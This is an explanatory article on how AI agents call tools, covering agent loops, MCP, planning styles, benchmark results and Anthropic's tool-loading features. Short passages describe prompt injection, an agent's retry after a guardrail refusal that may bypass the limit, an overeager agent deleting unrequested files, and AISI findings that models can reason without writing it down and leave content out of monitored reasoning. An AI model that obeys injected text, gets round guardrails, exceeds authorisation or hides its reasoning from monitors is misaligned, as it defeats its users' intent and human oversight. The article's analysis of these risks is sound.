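# Multi-step tool use by AI agents, and the engineering of their tools, tests and guardrails

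## How a language model acts through tools

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot look up today's exchange rate, edit a file or send an email. Developers therefore give the model tools, which are ordinary software (such as a search engine, a calendar or a command line) that another program runs when the model writes a request for it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and using the results to choose its next step. Companies now use agents to write software, handle customer complaints, do research on the web and operate a computer through its screen.

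*How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that the model requests actions but never carries them out itself. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and the arguments for it. Software outside the model carries out the request, and the tool result is added to the text that the model can read. Engineers call this software the harness. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and the context, and carries out or refuses each tool call. The model sees a description of each tool and the results, but never the tool's code.

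### The loop, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt made up of standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first call runs the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the tool result gives the model the text it must change.

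A tool definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Tutorial* for developers builds an agent around a tool that creates calendar events. Without its options for recurring events, the definition looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_calendar_event",
  "description": "Create a calendar event with attendees.",
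  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["title", "start", "end"],
    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string"},
      "attendees": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
      "start": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"},
      "end": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
    }
  }
}
```

These few lines are all the information the model has about a tool at the start, so small choices in them matter. Each definition also takes up space in the prompt, which adds up when an agent has many tools. According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the company's engineers spent more time on one coding agent's tools than on its overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after the agent had moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the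 mistakes stopped.

Suppose a user asks the calendar agent to book a one-hour meeting for fifteen people on Monday, March 30, 2026, at a time that doesn't conflict with existing appointments, and to split the group if necessary. The agent also has a tool that lists the events on a given date. The calendar in Anthropic's tutorial rejects any event with more than ten attendees, but the tool definition doesn't include this limit. A run might go as follows.

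| Call | Tool and arguments | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_calendar_events`: March 30 | One meeting, 14:00 to 15:00 |
| 2 | `create_calendar_event`: 10:00 to 11:00, 15 attendees | Error: too many attendees (max 10) |
| 3 | `create_calendar_event`: 10:00 to 11:00, 8 attendees | Created |
| 4 | `create_calendar_event`: 11:00 to 12:00, the other 7 | Created |
| 5 | `list_calendar_events`: March 30 | Three meetings, no overlap |

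The model then writes a short message to the user, and the loop ends. The error in the second call reached the model the same way as any other result, with a flag to mark the failure. Because the error message included "max 10", the model could choose groups of eight and seven. With only "request failed", it would have had to guess the limit. In Anthropic's own example, where the user had not agreed to a split, the model also recovered, by reporting the limit and asking whether to hold two sessions or invite only ten people.

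The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which outside services offer tools to agents. The *Tools* section of its specification (2026) distinguishes protocol errors from execution errors. A model can seldom fix a protocol error, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. An execution error, such as a departure date in the past, comes with text that the model can use to correct its arguments and retry. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries a call with missing arguments two or three times before apologising to the user.

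These calls and results accumulate in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Bolin concedes that the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, because the harness resends the whole history with each request. Codex reduces the computation needed by leaving the old part of the prompt unchanged, so the server can reuse its earlier work. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation. An agent deep into a long task may therefore be working from a condensed version of its first steps.

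A loop can also end because it hits a limit. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, handling a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, and reports that all three now pass. This takes three rounds of tool use, so a limit of two would have stopped the agent before the edit. Developers can limit the number of rounds or the spending in dollars, but neither limit is set by default.

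The harness can also refuse a call. A guardrail is a check or limit that can stop or change an agent's action, regardless of the model's output. Developers who build on Claude Code can block particular tools, require a person's approval, or add their own code to inspect every call before it runs. The model receives a refusal as a tool result, and Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is useful after a mistyped command, but if the call was refused to enforce a limit, the new approach may bypass that limit.

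A sandbox works at a lower level, as an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It can cover less than a user expects. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from external MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Agents and workflows

The word "agent" has had many meanings. Willison complained in his blog post *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. His post discusses Anthropic's December 2024 essay of the same name, which makes a usable distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the steps in advance, and the model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses tools as it goes, whether it plans all the steps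 first or decides them one at a time.

The calendar task could be a workflow. A programmer would write code that fetches the day's events, finds the first free hour and creates the meeting, with the model perhaps drafting the invitation. Such a program is cheap and behaves the same way each time, but it would have halted at the ten-person limit unless the programmer had foreseen it. The agent got past the limit without such planning, though on another day it might have divided the group differently or left five people out. Anthropic advises using the simplest arrangement that does the job, and keeping agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more and take longer, and their errors can compound.

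### From function calls to runs of several hours

Researchers were teaching language models to use tools before any company sold the ability. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to systems such as Toolformer and ReAct, which trained or prompted a model to recognise when it needed a tool and to format the request. The commercial version followed on June 13, 2023, when OpenAI announced it in *Function calling and other API updates*. Developers could now describe their functions in a standard notation, and OpenAI had trained versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to reply with matching arguments. For example, the model could turn a question about the weather in Boston into a call to `get_current_weather`, so developers no longer had to extract its choice from a paragraph of prose.

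The same announcement warned that text in a tool's output could direct the model to do things its user never asked for, as a demonstration attack had shown. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. It works because a tool result enters the same context window as the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence in a web page as an order. OpenAI advised developers to take data only from trusted tools, and to ask the user before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something.

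Function calling lets a model request a tool, but each pairing of an application with an outside service still needed its own connector. Ten applications and twenty services could require two hundred connectors. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to remove that duplication. Each service sets up one MCP server, each application includes one MCP client, and any client can connect to any server, so the same applications and services need only thirty pieces of software. The client gets a list of tools from the server, with a name, description and schema for each, and passes it to the model. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server and returns the result.

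The protocol leaves many decisions to whoever builds the application. Its specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. It does require clients to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. The protocol also does not keep track of state between calls, so a server that keeps a shopping cart open has to return an identifier for the cart, and the model has to copy that identifier correctly into every later call.

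MCP nevertheless spread quickly. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one project can download the same kit many times.

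By then, runs had also become longer. Bolin wrote in January 2026 that a Codex agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request. In *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, a talk at Anthropic's developer conference, Ryhl (2026) assumed that agents were "working hours on complex tasks" and argued that existing ways of testing them fell short. Outside services had to adapt as well. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) described an extension for jobs too slow for one request and one reply. The server returns a durable reference, and the client can check on the job later, even after a crash. The work of building and testing everything around the model came to be called "harness engineering", a term Mullen and Gunderman (2026) used for Google's practice with coding agents in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*.

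### Why many steps are harder than one

Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that every step has to succeed, and that each succeeds with probability *p* however the others turn out. The chance that the whole task succeeds is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right will then finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time. It will finish a seventy-step task less than half the time, since 0.99^70 is about 0.49, and a task of three hundred steps about 5% of the time. (The same multiplication applies when a tester asks an agent to repeat a whole task without a failure.)

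Under this formula, the chance of success falls to one half after roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, which is 69 steps for an agent with 99% reliability per step and about 690 for one with 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, hardly noticeable on a short task, therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long.

Real success rates differ from *p*^*n* because agents notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, the effective success probability of each step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 0.99 and *r* at 0.9, this is 0.999, and the seventy-step task succeeds 93% of the time instead of 49%. An agent can repair only the errors it notices, so *r* depends on the tools as well as the model. The fifteen-person meeting produced an error message, but if the agent had booked the wrong Monday, the calendar would have returned "created"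 and the agent would have carried on. Anthropic therefore stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of running the code it has just written.

Errors are also correlated. An agent that has misread its task goes wrong at many steps, while one that has read it correctly may make no mistakes. If half of all tasks are easy, with every step certain to succeed, and half are hard, with a 98% chance of success at each step, the average is still 99%. But seventy-step runs now succeed 62% of the time, because all the easy ones succeed and about 24% of the hard ones do. Correlation raises the success rate here by concentrating failures in fewer runs. It also makes an agent's checks of its own work less reliable, because a test based on the same misreading as the program will pass. Early mistakes can also cause later ones, which Xu and colleagues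 count among the main weaknesses of agents that make calls strictly one after another. So *p*^*n* is useful as a general warning about long tasks, but it predicts a particular agent's success rate poorly.

The harm an error does matters as much as its frequency when a wrong tool call can delete a database rather than just produce a sentence the reader can ignore. This affects both testing and safety. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a test task a trial, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results the transcript, and the state of the environment afterwards the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The grader, which is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial succeeded, therefore has to check the database, and the trial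 has to run somewhere a failure does no damage. For safety, a check on a deletion has to come before the tool call runs, whereas an editor can correct a bad answer after it appears. The check has to cover well-intentioned actions as well as those caused by prompt injection. For example, an agent that tidies a project by deleting files its user never mentioned has taken an overeager action, which is one meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised.

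## Planning over many tool calls: one step at a time or a whole plan

An agent that needs several tool calls can choose each one after reading the previous result, or it can write out the whole sequence before making the first call. Most agents choose one call at a time, because developers have assumed that an agent must see every result to cope with errors. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, using questions that an agent answers by looking things up. Four models were about as accurate with a whole plan as with single steps, and planning the whole sequence typically used a third to a half as many tokens.

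### What the model knows when it commits to a step

The step-by-step style goes back to ReAct, a method from 2022. The model writes some reasoning, makes one tool call, reads the result and reasons again, so each choice is based on the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far. If a search returns nothing, or names an unexpected company, the model reads that result before taking its next step. The drawback is that every step needs a separate run of the model. Xu and colleagues also object that a single chain of calls prevents independent calls from running at the same time, though newer versions of the style let the model request several at once.

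In the plan-then-execute style, which includes Plan-and-Solve and ReWOO from 2023, the model writes all the tool calls before any of them runs. It has only the request and the tool definitions at that point, so later calls use placeholders for earlier results. The harness then runs the calls in order without consulting the model. Many earlier studies tested this style without letting the model revise the plan, and Otani and colleagues suspect that this is why it has a reputation for brittleness. In their version, when a call fails, the model gets all the results so far and rewrites the remaining steps. A surprising but valid result doesn't trigger a revision. The harness passes it to the next call, and the model may not see it until the end.

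A model can also write its plan as a program that calls the tools, as in CodeAct (2024) or Anthropic's programmatic tool calling. The model knows no more than it would when writing a list, but a program can contain loops and conditions, such as an instruction to try a company's former name if the first search finds nothing. The program can therefore handle any problem the model foresaw, without another model call. An unforeseen problem either crashes the program, which gives the model an error message to work from, or goes unnoticed. Otani and colleagues mention this style but did not test it.

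Let *q* be the request, *a*ₖ the *k*th tool call and *o*ₖ its result. A step-by-step agent chooses call *t* from *q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁. A whole-plan agent chooses every call from *q* alone, and after a failure at step *k* it chooses the remaining calls from *q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ. Both kinds of agent can therefore use the same history after a failure, but they differ in how often they use it. For this reason, Otani and colleagues expected whole plans to do as well as step-by-step choices, provided that the right events trigger a revision.

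### One question, counted in model calls

Otani and colleagues illustrate planning with the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" With simplified tool names, a whole plan looks like this:

```
$0 = get_employees("Google")
$1 = get_parent_company("Instagram")
$2 = get_employees($1)
$3 = larger($0, $2)
```

The model commits to the third line before looking up the parent company, using `$1` in place of the name. This approach needs two model calls, one to write the plan and one to turn the last result into an answer. A step-by-step agent needs five, one for each of the four tool calls and one for the answer, or four if it can request the two independent lookups together.

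Suppose the database stores the figure under `employee_counts`, and the first lookup fails because the agent used the name `employees`. The step-by-step agent makes one extra model call to correct the name, for a total of six. The whole-plan agent makes one extra call to rewrite the plan, for a total of three. In general, with *n* tool calls and *f* failures that each take one correction, the step-by-step agent makes *n* + *f* + 1 model calls and the whole-plan agent makes *f* + 2. The difference is always *n* − 1 calls, which becomes a smaller share of the total as failures increase.

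Fewer model calls use fewer tokens, because the harness resends the tool definitions and the history with each call. If the definitions and instructions take 5,000 tokens and each result adds 200, five model calls use 27,000 input tokens in total, 2.5 times the 10,800 that two calls use.

A valid but misleading result is a bigger problem when the agent plans every call in advance. If the database listed a ten-year-old headcount for Instagram's parent company, no call would fail, and the harness would run the comparison anyway. A step-by-step agent would see the old figure before comparing, though it might also miss the problem.

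### The planning-horizon experiment

Otani and colleagues at Megagon Labs define an agent's planning horizon as the number of steps it plans before acting. They used five sets of questions, with 3,044 tasks in all. Four of the sets concern databases of facts. The agent has 27 tools for one of these, KQA Pro, and seven for the other three, GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ. One GrailQA task is to find a film of under 60 minutes featuring the actor Taylor Lautner. Each task in the fifth set combines up to five questions from HotpotQA, which the agent answers from Wikipedia with one tool for searching and one for reasoning.

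Two of the four models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The other two were GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026. Agents using either planning style had the same tools, the same ten worked examples and almost the same prompt, which asked for either the entire plan or one action at a time. An agent could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures. Otani and colleagues ran each configuration three times and averaged the results.

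The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for planning everything at once and then for planning one step at a time. The last column gives the ratio of input tokens used one step at a time to those used with a whole plan, as a range across the four models.

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 | Gemini-3-Flash | Input ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 | 2.7–4.7 |
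| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 | 1.6–3.6 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 | 3.1–3.7 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 | 1.3–3.5 |
| HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 | 1.4–1.9 |

Working step by step scored higher in nine of the twenty pairings, and planning everything up front scored higher in eleven. The gap was under four percentage points in seventeen of the twenty. In the other three, working step by step lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by 15 points on GrailQA and 17 points on GraphQ, and raised Qwen3's score by almost ten points on HotpotQA.

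Otani and colleagues conclude that planning one step at a time has no consistent advantage, and the table supports this. But in their regression, it has a statistically significant lead on HotpotQA for both of the ordinary models. HotpotQA is the only one of the five sets in which the agent searches free text, so it is the closest to everyday research. For a weaker model searching free text, planning one step at a time may still be the better choice.

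Gemini's losses seem to come largely from repetition. Working step by step, it made the same call with the same arguments more than once in 29% of GrailQA tasks and 36% of GraphQ tasks, compared with 2% and zero with whole plans. In one HotpotQA run, the step-by-step agent searched for "What were the occupations of John Schlesinger?", got an error, and sent the identical search again. The whole-plan agent got similar errors on the same question, but it turned to the other director it had to check and later came back with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues suggest that rewriting the plan all the way to the final answer makes a model reconsider its strategy instead of retrying one step. Repetition does not always hurt accuracy much. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 40% of its HotpotQA tasks when working step by step, against 6% with whole plans, but its step-by-step accuracy was only about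 one point lower.

Otani and colleagues measured each task's depth, which is its longest chain of dependent calls, and its breadth, which is the total number of calls divided by the depth. (The Google question has a depth of three and a breadth of 4/3.) Greater depth and breadth lowered accuracy both for single steps and for whole plans, in most settings by similar amounts. If watching every result helps an agent cope with difficulty, accuracy should have fallen less with single steps.

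They also made the tools stricter, by turning off the matching of near-miss names or by limiting the Wikipedia search to its top result. Most scores changed by less than five points, and neither planning style was consistently less affected. Gemini was again the outlier, losing 19 points on HotpotQA with single steps and 6.5 with whole plans.

Whole plans used fewer input tokens than step-by-step work in all twenty pairings. The saving was largest on KQA Pro, where a step-by-step harness resends 27 tool definitions at every step. GPT-5-mini produced 1.4 to 2.2 times as many output tokens when it worked step by step, because it reasoned afresh before each call. The other three models produced fewer output tokens step by step. Otani and colleagues say that whole plans also reduced Gemini's output, but their figures show an increase.

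They treat tokens as a direct measure of cost and delay, which is too simple. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, and often discount input that the server has already processed. The three models that wrote more output with whole plans therefore probably saved less money than the input ratios suggest.

### Where the result applies

The experiment covers questions with definite answers, using read-only tools on data that does not change during the run. There, a harness can easily detect a failed lookup, because the tool returns nothing valid, and if a plan continues past a bad result, the worst outcome is a wrong answer. A plan that ends by deleting files or sending emails is riskier. An agent that repairs software also cannot list its edits before it has read the code. Otani and colleagues expect single steps to remain preferable for exploratory work. For example, an agent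 like the one in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which researches a topic on the web for tens of minutes, could hardly write all its search queries in advance.

Many agents mix the two styles, though Otani and colleagues studied only the choice of individual tool calls. Coding agents increasingly list the subtasks first, then decide the calls within each subtask as they go. Some systems have a separate planner agent write the list. The user can also reject the list before the work begins. Xu and colleagues describe a method called ADaPT that instead starts on the task directly and breaks it into parts only where it gets stuck.

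To keep the comparison fair, Otani and colleagues also had both kinds of agent write their tool calls as plain JSON, because the format models normally use does not allow for whole plans. Developers train current models extensively on the normal format, so the step-by-step agents may have done worse without it.

### How models learn to plan with tools

According to Xu and colleagues, a model without special training often gets tool arguments wrong and plans poorly over long tasks. Developers can start by fine-tuning it on transcripts of successful runs, which teaches it the format of a tool call and some common sequences of calls. At this stage the model learns by imitation and gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

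Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The model attempts a task in an environment with working tools, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Xu and colleagues state the general aim as maximising the expected value of *R* − *λC*, where *R* is the reward for the task, *C* measures the run's calls, time, money or risk, and *λ* sets how much *C* counts. If *λ* is zero, an agent loses no reward by making fifty calls to answer a question that needs four. A high *λ* favours short runs, but could also teach an agent to skip a check it needs. Nobody has to tell the model when to plan ahead, because training makes the higher-scoring habit more common.

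Developers can also train a model directly to recover from failures. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, a framework described by Xu and colleagues, introduces faults into recorded runs and rewards the model for diagnosing and repairing them.

This kind of training needs a large supply of isolated environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that after a security incident in July 2026, the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

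Many current models also make tool calls in the middle of their reasoning and continue from where they stopped once they have the result. In the experiment, GPT-5-mini produced extra output because it restarted its reasoning before every call, so a model that keeps its reasoning between calls should avoid part of that extra output.

Some models are trained inside one particular harness. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quotes Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, as saying that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness." Chua says the models learn skills this way that include using tools, checking repeatedly and shortening a long history, and that OpenAI shapes the harness around how the model plans and recovers from failure. Willison had not seen anyone at OpenAI acknowledge this before. A planning style that suits a Codex model in its own harness may therefore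 work less well elsewhere, and an experiment with a neutral prompt cannot detect the difference.

### How much delegated work agents finish

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks that its researchers delegate to them. Agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that some of the increase may reflect changes in what researchers delegate rather than better agents.

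Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but the drop is smaller than it would be if every step succeeded or failed independently. Under that assumption, a task twice as long, with twice as many steps, would cut a 46% success rate to 0.46², or about 21%, whereas OpenAI estimated 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, against an estimate of 13%. The difference could arise because agents repair their errors, because their failures cluster in certain tasks, or because researchers delegate long tasks only when they look suitable.

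The kind of work affects success more than its length does. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run and serve models. One guess is that monitoring is easier because an agent can repeat much the same check and report anything odd, while serving code has to work with a large existing system, and an early misunderstanding can spoil everything built on it. The success rates don't show whether failures came from bad planning or bad coding.

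Other figures in OpenAI's September report suggest that people still provide much of the direction. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. (OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.) Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by November, researchers OpenAI interviewed were still criticising the agents' research judgment.

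Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring an agent's ability to direct its own work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and the two companies' figures are not comparable.

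### Plans that the model does not write down

A written plan lets a person or a program check an agent's intentions before it acts. Monitors, which are often language models, already review an agent's tool calls, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI also published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

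One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model had reached about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes on a wider set of tasks. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

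AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave out content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

An agent that can do forty minutes of mathematics without writing anything down may also be able to plan a fair number of tool calls that way. Its written reasoning would then be an incomplete record of its plan. A plan that the harness executes line by line is a more dependable record of which calls will run, at least until a failure prompts a new plan. A monitor can compare the listed calls with what the user asked for, even if the model hasn't explained why it chose them.

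## Anthropic's redesign of tool definitions and tool results

Before a model can plan with its tools, it has to read their definitions, which can fill much of its context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, describes an agent connected to five workplace services. The definitions of their 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. GitHub's 35 tools accounted for 26,000 and Slack's 11 for 21,000. Connecting Jira would have added another 17,000. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

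Tool definitions also fill much of the context window at other organisations. At PayPal, the definitions of all the tools total 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent in which definitions from MCP servers used 40% of the context budget at startup. PayPal has about 2,000 tools, so its definitions average roughly 70 tokens each, compared with 950 in Anthropic's example, which shows that the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions use.

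Anthropic also found that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools had similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The company released three features in response: tool search, programmatic tool calling, and sample calls inside tool definitions.

### Loading definitions on demand

Tool search keeps most tool definitions out of the context window until the model needs them. The developer still sends every definition to Anthropic's servers, but marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`. At the start, the context contains only the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any unmarked definitions. To do something on GitHub, for example, the model searches for "github". The search compares this query with the tools' names and descriptions, and the server adds the full definitions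 of the matching tools to the context. The model can then call them as usual.

In a setup with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the context in use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Tool definitions had taken up 72,000 of the original tokens. The search tool and the three to five definitions it loaded took about 3,500. Anthropic calls the overall drop an 85% reduction, though its totals work out to 89%.

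Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points because it started higher, but errors fell by a similar share, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5.

Tool search can also use more tokens than it saves. Suppose an agent has eight tools with definitions of 300 tokens each, and uses all of them in every session. Loading all the definitions at the start takes 2,400 tokens. With tool search, the agent still loads those 2,400 tokens, plus 500 for the search tool, and makes at least one extra model call. Anthropic recommends the feature for agents with ten or more tools, or with more than 10,000 tokens of definitions, and suggests always keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded.

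The search can also miss the right tool. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested agents that had to search by keyword for their tools among 511. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools in a reference solution, while the weaker GLM 4.6V found 70%. Some of the missed tools may not have been needed, since a task can have several valid solutions.

OpenAI's test supports the token saving but not the gain in accuracy. *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that, on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, putting the servers behind tool search cut total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. GPT-5.4 may already have been good at picking from a long list of tools, in which case removing the list would not have helped it much.

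Independent tests differ on how much a long list of tools reduces accuracy. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models at the consulting firm PwC. When they added irrelevant definitions to bring the total to 128, accuracy with ordinary tool calls fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. But the added tools came from unrelated fields, so the test contained few of the near-identical names that caused problems for Anthropic. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which accuracy dropped by 7% to 85% as definitions grew from 8,000 to 120,000 tokens.

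Patel and colleagues also tried a cruder form of on-demand loading, in which the model had to look through files to find its tools. Accuracy fell by 32 points with 128 tools. Deferring definitions therefore helps only if the model can find them easily.

### Letting code read the results

Tool results can take up even more of the context window than tool definitions. With ordinary tool calls, every result goes to the model, including data it needs only to calculate a total. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes its plan as code, and that code receives the results instead.

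Developers choose which tools the model's script may call, and Anthropic's servers turn those tools into Python functions. The script runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The developer's harness carries out the call and returns the result to the script, which then resumes. Only the script's printed output enters the model's context.

Anthropic's example is a manager who asks which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget in the third quarter. The agent has three tools, which list the team, fetch one person's expenses and look up the budget for a job level. A simple script for the task could look like this:

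```python
team = await get_team_members("engineering")
over = []
for person in team:
    budget = await get_budget_by_level(person["level"])
    items = await get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > budget["travel_limit"]:
        over.append((person["name"], spent))
print(over)
```

Anthropic's version is faster because it looks up each job level only once and fetches everyone's expenses in parallel. Both scripts give the model the same kind of short answer.

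| | Ordinary tool calls | Programmatic tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Team list | The model reads 20 entries | Only the script reads it |
| Expenses | The model reads over 2,000 lines | Only the script reads them |
| Budgets | The model reads one per job level | Only the script reads them |
| Arithmetic | The model adds up 20 sets of expenses | The script adds them up |
| Final result | The model works it out from the data | The model reads two or three names with amounts |

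Anthropic says the raw expense data is over 50 kilobytes in one passage and 200 kilobytes in another. It gives the size of the script's output as one kilobyte. At roughly four characters per token, the model reads about 250 tokens instead of between 12,500 and 50,000.

The number of model calls a script saves depends on how the agent would otherwise make its tool calls. If the team has four job levels, the task takes 25 tool calls. An agent that makes them one at a time needs 26 model calls, including one for the answer. An agent that can request independent calls together needs three, and one that writes a script needs two. Anthropic assumes the slowest alternative, one tool call at a time, when it claims that a script with 20 calls saves 19 or more model calls.

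The script also hides anything odd in the data from the model. It adds up every line the expenses tool returns, so a duplicate receipt or an office chair filed under travel would count towards someone's total. A model reading all 2,000 lines might notice the chair, though it might also get the sum wrong. Anthropic therefore advises against programmatic calling when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

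On complex research tasks, programmatic calling cut Anthropic's average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The reduction was far smaller than in the travel example, which suits the method unusually well because thousands of lines reduce to a few names. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark that Anthropic calls GIA.

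Patel and colleagues compared code with ordinary tool calls on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Three older OpenAI models caused the difference by writing the characters `\n` where their scripts needed real line breaks, which crashed any script longer than one line. Without those three models, code averaged 82.3% and ordinary calls 78.0%. The GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, gained 4 to 11 points with code.

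Code used more tokens than ordinary calls until a task needed about 26 parallel calls, because the instructions for writing scripts were long. But the tools in this experiment were stand-ins that only returned their own arguments, so code had no large results to keep out of the model's context. With real data, code should start saving tokens after fewer calls. The experiment also didn't test whether a script handles real results correctly.

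Code had a clearer advantage for very large batches of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 never managed to make 100 ordinary calls at once, although it had no trouble with 70. It made all 100 when it could write them as code. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 as ordinary calls, so the limit does not apply to every model.

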